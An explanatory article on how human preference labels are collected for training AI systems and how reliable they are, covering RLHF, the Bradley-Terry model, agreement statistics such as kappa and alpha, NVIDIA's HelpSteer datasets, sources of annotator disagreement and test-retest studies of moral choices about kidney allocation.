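# Which Parts of Human Preference Can Be Learned Reliably from Labels

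## How human judgments become training labels

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgments. They pay people to pick the better of two chatbot answers, mark an online comment as toxic or acceptable, or say whether an act in a short story is wrong. Each record of one person's judgment on one item is a label, and that person is an annotator. Annotators can be crowd workers on a website, specialists with a degree in the subject, or participants in a survey.

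Human labels matter most where no answer key exists. A program can check a sum or run code, and developers now do much of their training on such tasks. They fall back on preferences when there is no right answer, according to Lambert's lecture on training language models, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. Examples include which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that these labels are not ground truth, unlike those in a mathematical dataset. Annotators follow instructions, work under time pressure and judge from within a culture, and they may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Developers therefore have to find out which of the labels are reliable.

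### One label from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why her basil keeps dying, and two language models each write an answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators compare pairs of answers like these for a public NVIDIA dataset. An annotator reads both answers and rates them on a scale from −3 (answer 1 is much better) to +3 (answer 2 is much better), with no zero. He may search the web but may not use AI tools. Suppose he picks +2 and writes a sentence or two to justify it. Three to five annotators judge each item independently, and in this example three others choose +2, +1 and −1.

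To clean the data, the team then keeps the three labels that lie closest together, here +2, +2 and +1, and discards the −1. The average is 1.67, which rounds to +2, so the dataset records answer 2 as better, with no trace of the −1. If only three people had answered, with +2, +1 and −2, the team would have dropped the whole item. Wang and colleagues drop any item whose three closest labels differ by more than two points, because they take this to mean that the task was too subjective or that annotators overlooked something. Items that average out to zero stay in the public release but are not used in training. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions contributed, and about 40,000 items remained.

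Some projects instead ask annotators to rate a single answer, say 4 out of 5. Others have them compare answers on a scale that includes a tie. Anthropic used an eight-point scale without a tie for its early Claude models, so annotators had to favor one answer. Lambert notes that, whatever the scale, almost everyone trains on pairs with one chosen and one rejected answer, so the training data usually omits how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen one.

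The pairs are used to train a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number for each answer. Training pushes the number for the chosen answer above the number for the rejected one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

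In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT's developers used 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this stage, so the reward model's scores stood in for the contractors' judgment. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, which also subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted far from its starting point, partly to keep its summaries close to the kind of text the reward model had learned to score.

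The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that it is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on worked examples and on problems whose answers a program can check. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the same pairs.

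### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator picks one answer over the other:

P(A over B) = logistic(r_A − r_B), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5, the difference is 1. The logistic of 1 is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so the formula predicts that 73 percent of choices will go to A. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding 100 to both scores does not change it, as Lambert points out. A score of 1.5 therefore does not mean that an answer is good.

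Training fits the scores to the recorded choices. For each pair, the algorithm computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the answer the annotator chose. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss. If three in four annotators choose A, the best-fitting difference between the scores is about 1.1, which gives A a probability of 75 percent. If they split evenly, the best-fitting difference is zero, the same as when two answers are so alike that everyone picks at random.

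### Reliability and validity

Whether labels deserve this much trust is a question about measurement, and survey researchers have long had terms for such questions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to labelling, using the example of a man who is asked in a survey how many hours of television he watched on an average day last week. The correct answer is three, but he says two, and when he is asked again he says four.

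A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result. Classical test theory defines reliability as the share of the variance in people's answers that comes from true differences between them. If people's true viewing times have a variance of 4 and memory errors in their answers add a variance of 1, reliability is 4/5, or 0.8.

Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. Suppose the researchers want to measure all the time people spend watching video, and the man now answers "three" every time because he counts the set in the living room but forgets the two hours a day he watches on his phone. His answers are perfectly reliable but two hours too low, and asking him again won't reveal the error. Similarly, an annotator who always picks the longer answer produces reliable labels, but a developer can't learn from them which answer was more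 helpful.

### Parts of a preference

A label such as "answer 2 is better" combines many judgments. In an example from Lambert's lecture, an annotator compares the one-word reply "Paris" with a longer one that adds a date and the Eiffel Tower, and picks the longer one. The label is the same whether he wanted the extra facts or likes longer answers.

Researchers can separate the qualities combined in an overall preference by asking about each one, such as correctness or length. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators rate summaries separately for coverage, accuracy and coherence. Ouyang and colleagues collected yes-or-no labels on whether an answer made things up, ignored the instruction or gave harmful advice. They first asked more broadly whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped that question because annotators had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text.

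Human preference can also be divided by subject. The same people may agree about computer code but disagree about politics or what counts as harm. Some datasets omit whole subjects. For example, Wang and colleagues removed potentially unsafe prompts and answers before annotation, so a model can learn little from their labels about where harm begins.

The parts of a moral judgment are the considerations behind it. Someone who calls an act wrong may be reacting to what the person who did it intended or to how many people it killed. Psychologists separate the two by changing one detail of a story and checking whether the judgment changes.

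### Three tests

Researchers can check whether people agree about any part of human preference by measuring inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same item the same label. High agreement suggests that one label can represent the whole group. Low agreement suggests that the item is unclear, that some annotators made mistakes, or that they want different things. Because annotators sometimes agree by chance, researchers often report a corrected score, kappa or alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would give. The contractors whose labels trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. If each answer in a pair wins half the time, chance agreement is 50 percent, and kappa is (0.726 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.45. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small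 ones, and they attribute this figure partly to filtering out outlying labels and disputed items.

Test-retest stability is how often a person gives the same item the same label when asked again later. A stable label suggests a lasting opinion that a model could learn, while a label that changes suggests that the person was tired, was swayed by the wording, or had no opinion.

If a judgment holds across cultures, labels from one country can probably serve users in another. If it does not, either people's values differ or they understand the question differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) observes that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Psychologists say that a question has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in every group that answers it.

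These tests measure reliability. A judgment could pass all of them yet lack validity, because annotators in twenty countries might all prefer confident prose and still prefer it a month later.

### Three readings of disagreement

Researchers disagree about what it means when annotators split. Standard practice treats the split as error around one true answer. Chew and colleagues write a label as μ + ε, where μ is the item's true value and ε is an error that may come from a difficult item, an annotator's habits or a passing distraction. On this view, more labels help: if each annotator is right 70 percent of the time and they err independently, a majority of five is right about 84 percent of the time. A more elaborate method, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, assumes a hidden true label for every item and estimates those labels together with each annotator's error rates,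 as *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) describes. According to *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025), the traditional methods for settling conflicting labels assume that disagreements are errors. NVIDIA's discarding of outliers follows much the same logic.

Some disagreement between annotators is clearly error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) attributes part of it, even on simple tasks, to lapses of attention and unclear guidelines, which better task design can fix. But treating disagreement as error never suited preferences well. An early paper on the method, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), reports that its comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, and that annotators who understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent still disagreed a good deal.

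Pluralists hold that much of the split reflects real differences between people. Each annotator has her own truth, μ + δ, where δ is a personal deviation that persists when she answers again. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call an answer correct if evidence can settle it or nearly everyone accepts it, and reasonable if the evidence is inconclusive or only a sizeable share of people accept it. They object that RLHF fits a model to the "average" preference and so treats human variation as noise. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) ask whose labels a model should learn, since a majority vote overrides minority groups. They expect much of the disagreement over questions such as what counts as harassment to be irreducible. Their system predicts each annotator's label separately and lets a developer choose who sits on a simulated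 jury. When 18 moderators of online communities picked juries to judge comments for toxicity, the verdict changed on 14 percent of items.

Pluralists want different things from a model. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the options with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A model could set out the range of positions people hold, or argue faithfully from one stated priority, such as access for people with limited mobility. It could also give each position as often as people in the population hold it.

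Both accounts assume that the label records something that already existed, either a fact about the item or a view in the annotator's head. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt this for many questions about values, where they think people often make up an answer on the spot. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. They also draw on the psychologist Paul Slovic, who concluded in *The Construction of Preference* that people often construct their preferences while someone is asking for them. He based this partly on evidence that equivalent ways of asking produce systematically different answers. For example, a person may choose A over B but give B the higher mark when scoring each separately. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do have stable preferences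 where one answer is clearly better.

One annotator might mark the remark "You're being ridiculous", an example from Chew and colleagues, as offensive while another does not. If the disagreement comes from error, one of them is wrong, and a few more annotators should settle the matter. If each applied her own standard correctly, as a pluralist would say, we should expect each to give the same label again next month. If they made up their answers on the spot, either might switch.

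## Which qualities of an answer annotators agree on

Raw agreement can mislead because annotators sometimes agree by chance, which happens more often when one label is common. Suppose two annotators each label 90 percent of comments "fine" and 10 percent "toxic" without reading them. Both will choose "fine" for 81 percent of comments (0.9 × 0.9) and "toxic" for 1 percent, so they will agree on 82 percent.

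### Correcting for chance

The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who published it in 1960:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each assigned labels at their usual rates but ignored the items. For the two who read nothing, observed and expected agreement are both 82 percent, so kappa is 0. The InstructGPT contractors agreed less often, 73 percent of the time, but their kappa was about 0.45, meaning they achieved nearly half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

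Percent agreement and kappa can differ greatly. *PairPref* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a chatbot applies remembered user preferences in the right situations. Two annotators checked its test items. They agreed 99.25 percent of the time on whether the remembered preference applied, with a kappa of 0.985. They also checked whether 200 pairs of items were properly matched. One annotator accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, which gives 99.5 percent agreement but a kappa of 0. Kappa could be high on the first question because both answers were common. On the second, there was at most one bad pair to find, and the annotators disagreed about it, so their labels give no evidence that they could recognise a bad pair.

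On a rating scale, two annotators who give an answer a 3 and a 4 disagree less than two who give it a 0 and a 4. Weighted kappa accounts for this, usually by squaring the gap between ratings, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. With squared gaps, weighted kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between annotators to the average squared gap expected by chance.

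Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). The InstructGPT contractors disagreed on 27.4 percent of choices, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance, so alpha is about 1 − 0.274/0.50, or 0.45 again. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus* that alpha also works with any number of annotators, allows missing labels, and lets the researcher choose how to measure the distance between two labels. This suits crowdsourced data, in which each annotator usually sees only a small part of the data.

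Researchers often call a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial", following a scale from 1977. James points out that not everyone accepts these thresholds and that scores from different tasks are hard to compare.

### Five qualities of the same answers

The best public comparison of different qualities comes from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset released by NVIDIA. About 1,000 annotators in the United States scored chatbot answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities. Helpfulness was the overall rating, correctness covered accuracy and completeness, and coherence covered clarity and self-consistency. Complexity ranged from language a child could follow to language only an expert would use, and verbosity ranged from terse to long-winded.

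The guidelines illustrate the scales with a question about whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same content gets 3 and 2.

The team measured weighted kappa at three stages:

| Quality | Initial collection | After improvements | After final filter | Mean score (0–4) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
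| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 2.96 | 1.27 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 2.87 | 1.27 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 2.00 | 0.76 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 3.64 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 1.70 | 0.70 |

Between the first two stages, the team and its contractor settled unclear cases, such as whether coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account and how to score helpfulness when the request was unclear. In the same period, they used up to five annotators per answer and kept the three whose scores were closest. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and the contractor threw out the work of annotators it did not trust or who regularly disagreed with others. In the last step, the team removed the samples where annotators still differed by more than two points on helpfulness, about 10 percent of the total.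 Over the whole project, it discarded roughly half of all annotations.

Some of the rise in kappa follows automatically from this selection. If five people labeled each item A or B by tossing a coin, at least three labels would always match, so keeping the three closest would give perfect agreement and a kappa of 1. The effect in HelpSteer2 is much weaker, because the team added the fourth and fifth annotators only when the first three disagreed widely, and answers had an average of 3.41 annotators. Even so, 0.79 measures agreement only among the labels kept after cleaning. The initial 0.47 is closer to how well people agree when they receive guidelines and start work, though it also includes careless work.

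The last filter was based only on helpfulness. It raised agreement on helpfulness and correctness by about 0.08 each, but on complexity and verbosity by only 0.01. Agreement on correctness rose with agreement on helpfulness because the two are nearly the same measurement here, with scores that correlate at 0.94. Either annotators find an answer helpful mainly when it is right and complete, or annotators who have just given an answer a high mark for one quality tend to give it a high mark for the other.

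The guidelines define verbosity as how long an answer is relative to what the user wanted, so two answers of equal length can get different scores. Annotators have to guess what the user expected, which may be why kappa is only 0.55 even though anyone can count words.

### Why coherence scores low

A kappa of 0.43 for coherence could mean that people disagree about what is coherent, or that nearly every answer was coherent, which would leave little variation for annotators to agree about. The average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, and Wang and colleagues remark that coherence was no longer a challenge for the stronger models that wrote the answers.

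A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that annotators' scores were slightly closer together, in points on the scale, for coherence than for helpfulness. If two annotators drew scores at random from the same distribution, the average squared gap between them would be twice the variance, which is 2 × 1.27², or 3.2, for helpfulness and 2 × 0.65², or 0.84, for coherence. Subtracting weighted kappa from 1 gives the actual gap as a fraction of this chance gap: 1 − 0.791 = 0.209 for helpfulness and 1 − 0.428 = 0.572 for coherence. The actual average squared gap was therefore about 0.67 for helpfulness and 0.48 for coherence.

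The calculation assumes that the published spreads describe single annotators' scores. If they describe averages of three annotators' scores, both gaps are about 0.78. Either way, annotators did not disagree more about coherence than about helpfulness. Under the first assumption, kappa for coherence would have been about 0.85 if the answers had varied as much in coherence as in helpfulness and annotators' scores had stayed as close together.

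The narrow range therefore better explains the final figure, but not why kappa began at 0.169. The annotators then had no clear rule on whether an answer that contradicted an earlier turn counted as incoherent, so some of them may have been scoring different things. The low figure matters to a developer whatever its cause, because a reward model trained on these labels gets few examples of incoherent answers, and most of the small differences between a 3 and a 4 would not hold with a different annotator.

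*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) shows the same effect with four AI judges, who checked whether legal answers stuck to their source documents. The judges agreed 84.3 percent of the time, but kappa was low because 86 percent of the answers got the label "fully supported".

In NVIDIA's newer dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators compare two answers overall, so agreement can be measured by subject but not by quality. Wang and colleagues report a kappa between 0.894 and 0.897 for general questions, science and computer code, and 0.857 for languages other than English. A different company recruited the annotators for the other languages, and they chose "slightly better" more often. Their labels were therefore less spread out, which can lower kappa even when people disagree no more. By the calculation above, their average squared gap was 0.83, so they disagreed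 a little more than the annotators for code (0.76) and a little less than those for general questions (0.87) and science (0.90).

### When people prefer different answers

Cleaned datasets hide the cases where annotators want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual labels in two datasets and restored the disputed items that NVIDIA had dropped from one of them, HelpSteer2.

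The other dataset, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators compared each pair and marked either a tie or a slight or significant preference for one answer. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every annotator marked a tie or only a slight preference. For example, a pair diverged if three annotators significantly preferred A and one slightly preferred B. By this definition, 39 percent of MultiPref pairs diverged.

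HelpSteer2's annotators scored each answer separately, so the researchers subtracted one helpfulness score from the other. They treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as significant, and found that annotators diverged on 24 percent of pairs. Under a stricter definition, where some annotators must significantly prefer one answer while others significantly prefer the other, they diverged on 11 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2.

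Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure is about half the 0.791 that NVIDIA reports for helpfulness in the same project. It is lower partly because it includes the disputed items that NVIDIA's figure excludes, and partly because a preference calculated from two scores contains the errors in both.

To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. The shares for the ten causes add up to more than 100 percent because a pair can have several causes.

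| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
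| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Differences in length are the most common source of disagreement in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. An unclear request can also split annotators, even when both answers are good. When a user asked for a model to pretend to be a database server, one model introduced itself as a server and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. The user could have meant either. Refusals rarely cause disagreement in HelpSteer2, probably because few of its requests led to refusals.

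Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes, which challenges the usual practice of treating disagreement as noise. They also found that standard reward models still predict a clear winner on pairs that divide annotators. The ranking of the causes is less certain than the main conclusion. In a sample of 50, an observed share of 20 percent is compatible with a true share of about 11 to 33 percent, and the three coders agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2.

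The annotators also had to infer other people's reasons. A 356-word answer is longer than a 53-word one whether or not length decided anyone's choice, so a careless annotator could produce the same split.

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) studied a widely used set of preference labels that Anthropic released in 2022, most of them about helpfulness and the rest about harmlessness. They first compared the labels with the outputs of eight reward models. Then three people relabelled 160 of the items and wrote down their reasoning.

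A label that nearly everyone else rejects is more likely to be a mistake than one on which careful annotators split. When all eight models and most of the new annotators rejected the original label, 64 percent of cases were plain mistakes. In one, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original annotator preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog what it needs over one that suggested a dog bed and toys. When the three new annotators disagreed with each other, only 2 percent of cases were mistakes. In 37 percent of those cases they differed on how good an answer had to be, in 29 percent they used different criteria, and in 28 percent the question was a matter of taste, such as where to go on a trip.

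The new annotators could also choose "both are good" or "both are bad", options the original annotators did not have. They agreed with each other more on harmlessness than on helpfulness, and Yeh and colleagues think this was because they often agreed that both answers were bad. An annotator who has to pick the better of two harmful answers cannot record that both are harmful, so the pair enters the training data as an example of a good answer preferred to a bad one.

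### Describing an answer and preferring it

In HelpSteer2, verbosity scores have almost no correlation with helpfulness scores (0.06), but Zhang and colleagues found that verbosity was the most common reason for annotators to disagree about which answer was more helpful. Both findings can be true because annotators may agree about which answer is longer but disagree about whether longer is better. If half of them like long answers and half like short ones, their preferences cancel out in the average.

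*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this difference. Two models answered the question of what a linear graph is in mathematics. One wrote a long reply with headings, bullet points and applications. The other wrote a few plain paragraphs with a wrong definition that contradicted its own example. Three people rated how similar the answers were in form, and all three gave the lowest mark, 1 out of 5. In an earlier study, 25 people had rated how good each answer was. The long answer averaged 3.2 out of 5, and the short, wrong one averaged 3.9. Ratings of the long answer varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.26.

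Qiu and colleagues asked eight people to rate how alike the answers were in 90 such pairs and to ignore which answer was better. Alpha was 0.606 for similarity of form, 0.329 for similarity of meaning, and 0.373 for a single overall impression.

Part of this difference comes from how the researchers built the test. They edited some answers to vary the headings, bullet points, openings and endings, which gave the raters clear differences in form to agree about. Two people's ratings were within one point of each other 84 percent of the time for form and 82 percent for meaning, so the lower alpha for meaning, as with coherence, may be due in large part to a narrower spread of ratings. Still, people could describe form at least as consistently as content, although form is among the things they most often disagree about when they choose an answer.

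*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the distinction directly. It divides a preference into perception, which is how someone compares two answers on each quality, and prioritization, which is how much each quality counts. It models the probability of choosing A as logistic(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …), where each d is +1 if A has more of a quality and −1 if B has more, each w is the weight the person gives that quality, and b is a constant.

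Suppose two annotators agree that A is more concise and B is more detailed, and b is zero. Ann gives conciseness a weight of 2 and detail a weight of 1, so her total is 2 − 1 = 1 and she picks A 73 percent of the time. Ben's weights are reversed, so his total is −1 and he picks A 27 percent of the time. They usually choose differently even though they agree on how the answers differ.

Seven people judged 23 pairs of answers in this way. Any two of them agreed on which answer was better 62.1 percent of the time, but they agreed on which answer had more of a given quality 92.3 percent of the time. The result fits the theory well, though it comes from a small and unusual set. The researchers picked 21 of the 23 pairs because AI judges had disagreed about them, and chose cases where the differences were easy to inspect. They also asked about only two or three qualities per pair. On ordinary pairs,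 the two figures would probably be closer together.

Cao and colleagues ran a far larger version with AI models as judges, covering 50,013 pairs and 87 qualities. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 percent of the comparisons of single qualities. But this figure includes only comparisons where both models gave a definite answer and repeated it after the two replies swapped places, about 22 percent of the total. When the researchers also counted "no clear difference" as an answer, the models agreed less about single qualities (kappa 0.425) than about the winner (0.491). The models often disagreed about whether the replies differed at all on a given quality.

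The average also combines qualities with very different levels of agreement. Models that chose different winners agreed 91.5 percent of the time about which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2 percent of the time about which was more factually accurate. In HelpSteer2, by contrast, people agreed most about correctness. The results probably differ because accuracy strongly affects which answer a judge chooses, so two judges that choose different winners have often disagreed about the facts.

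If people differ mainly in their priorities, telling them which quality to judge should raise agreement. Annotators for *Omni-Reward* (2025), a dataset that covers text and several other media, judged each item by its own written criterion and reached an alpha of 0.701. Some of that agreement comes from selection, because the researchers had first removed 23 percent of the samples for having a criterion that was too vague or too specific, and another 15 percent because annotators could not agree. The result also doesn't show whether annotators already agreed about each quality or agreed because of the instructions.

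The distinction matters for training because a preference label records only which answer the annotator preferred. Ann and Ben disagree only about what an answer should be like, but their labels, "A is better" and "B is better", make them seem to disagree about the answers themselves. Separate labels for length, accuracy and format would preserve what they agree on, though someone would still have to decide how much each quality should count.

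### Whether the items or the question cause disagreement

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested two common assumptions among developers on 720 items from the Anthropic dataset. The first is that some items are simply hard to judge and that developers can find and remove them. The second is that people judge more reliably when they compare two answers than when they score one at a time.

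The 33 annotators were students in a graduate computer science course, and two of them judged each item. Each student scored answers one by one from 1 to 5. At another time, they compared the same answers in pairs, in a different order. Quality was deliberately left undefined in the instructions.

Annotators did not agree more when they compared answers than when they scored each answer separately. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the separate scores and 0.43 for comparisons that included the strength of the preference. When the researchers converted the scores into preferences, the figures were 0.38 for the converted scores and 0.40 for the direct comparisons.

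However, people disagreed about mostly different items under the two methods. The researchers called an item ambiguous when its two annotators were at least three points apart, as they were for about 10 percent of the single scores and 13 percent of the comparisons. The two sets of ambiguous items overlapped by only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Two unrelated sets of this size would overlap by a little over 0.1, so some items are probably harder than others, but most items that looked ambiguous under one method did not under the other.

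The contested items changed even more when several small language models labeled the same data instead of people. The overlap between the items on which two models disagreed and those on which people disagreed was less than 0.07. This does not show what would happen with a different group of people.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on task design than on the items, and that the two formats may measure different things. Scoring one answer may make people think about whether it is acceptable, while comparing two answers draws attention to their differences. A developer who removes ambiguous items after collecting comparisons would then remove items that are ambiguous only in that format. Combining the two sets of labels barely changed alpha, which was 0.45 with all four labels per item and 0.44 with the comparisons alone.

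Random variation would explain much of this equally well. If a student's scores shift from day to day, repeating the same task would also produce a new set of ambiguous items, but the researchers ran each format only once. One of their results makes this explanation more plausible. A student's preferences matched across the two formats 60 percent of the time, while two different students making the same direct comparison agreed 59 percent of the time. If lasting differences in taste caused most of the disagreement, students should have agreed with themselves much more often than with each other, unless the change of format altered what they were judging.

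## Whether the same person gives the same answer twice

Dsouza and Kovatchev changed the format between sittings, so their results cannot show how inconsistent the students were. A cleaner test would ask the same person the same question in the same form on a later day.

Researchers who collect labels seldom check whether the same person gives the same answer twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of research on language processing and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, cite the same count and interviewed ten researchers about their own annotation projects. Very few had tried this check, and one said of checking your own work, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Many of the 80,000 papers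 involve no annotators, so the count overstates how neglected the check is. But more than half of the 56 papers are about machine translation, and only one is about abusive language.

Consistency also depends on the time between the two answers. In most of the 56 papers that report this gap, annotators answered the repeated items within a single session, when they may have remembered their earlier answers. Two of the papers compared gaps, one from a few minutes to a few days and the other from a week to a month. In both, people became less consistent as the gap grew.

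Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own retest, in which sixteen American crowd workers labeled 200 texts twice, two weeks apart. Workers gave the same label both times in 74.2 percent of cases, while two different workers agreed in 66.7 percent. Self-agreement was 74.4 percent on whether a post was offensive and 69.2 percent on whether a text was positive, negative or objective. It was little better on questions that sound more factual, at 72.6 percent on whether one sentence follows from another and 80.5 percent on whether a word refers to something. All sixteen workers scored between 67.5 and 81.5 percent, so the result was not caused by a few careless ones.

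These figures probably understate the stability of ordinary labels, because the researchers picked texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Such selection may also explain an odd result in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), in which two annotators rated the subjectivity of 250 mostly disputed texts again after four months. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. A text often enters a disputed set because someone gave it an unusual score that day, and a second score tends to be less unusual, so an annotator's new scores can match a colleague's new scores better than their own old ones. One annotator also suggested that after several subjective texts in a row, the next one may have looked more objective than it was.

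### Choosing who gets a kidney

Asking a question twice shows whether a person's answer changed, but not whether she usually leans one way. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) therefore repeated their questions many times in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Each question described two patients who needed a kidney and asked which should get the only one available. Participants judged 60 such pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks.

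Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers designed three so that nearly everyone would agree and three so that people would disagree. They swapped the patients' positions and reordered their details to make the repeats harder to notice.

In Study One, patients differed in the decades of life they would gain, their dependent children, their past drinking and their past crimes. In Study Two, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, obesity and the hours they could work afterwards. Each repeated pair in Study Two appeared twice per session. In one contested pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited 5 years and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited 3 years and could work longer hours, but was obese.

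Boerstler and colleagues define stability as how often a participant chose whichever patient she chose more often. Someone who picks the same patient in 8 of 10 showings is 80 percent stable. These are the results from the 52 people in Study Two who answered at least 300 questions:

| Repeated pair | Choices for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pair 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
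| Clear pair 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Clear pair 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Contested pair 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Contested pair 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Contested pair 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Participants as a group split almost evenly on the pair described above (contested pair 2), but most individuals favored one patient fairly consistently. Only 5 of the 52 participants chose the same patient every time on all the repeated pairs.

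Stability is higher than ordinary retest agreement because it measures how often a person gives their more common answer, which cannot be less than 50 percent of the time. Even someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59 percent on average, since one side nearly always comes up more often. Someone who picks one patient 86 percent of the time would give matching answers on two random occasions about 76 percent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Participants varied a good deal, and accounting for this raises average agreement to roughly 80 percent for the contested pairs. About one repeated answer in five would therefore differ from the first, compared with one or two in a hundred for the clear pairs.

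Study One showed the same pattern more weakly. Its clear pairs were at least 99 percent stable, and its other three pairs were between 89.7 and 95.3 percent stable. Of those three, only the least stable split people as much as the researchers had intended. Only 19 people gave enough answers to count.

Both studies probably overestimate how consistently the average annotator answers. More than a third of recruited participants dropped out or answered too few questions, and the researchers discarded any session with a failed attention check. Answering hundreds of similar questions may also have helped the remaining participants settle into a routine.

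### Close calls and hasty answers

The inconsistency doesn't seem to come from carelessness, which a developer could fix by slowing people down. On contested pair 2, participants took an average of 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual answer and 13.7 seconds when they gave a different one. In Study Two they also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time on any repeated pair.

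Having too many details to compare also doesn't seem to be why participants wavered. They were 99 percent stable on clear pair 1, even though its patients differed on all five features, just as the patients in every contested pair did.

How close the two patients were by a participant's own standards did predict instability. Boerstler and colleagues measured this by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, which gave every feature a weight. A patient's score is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight, and a small gap between two patients' scores means the choice was close.

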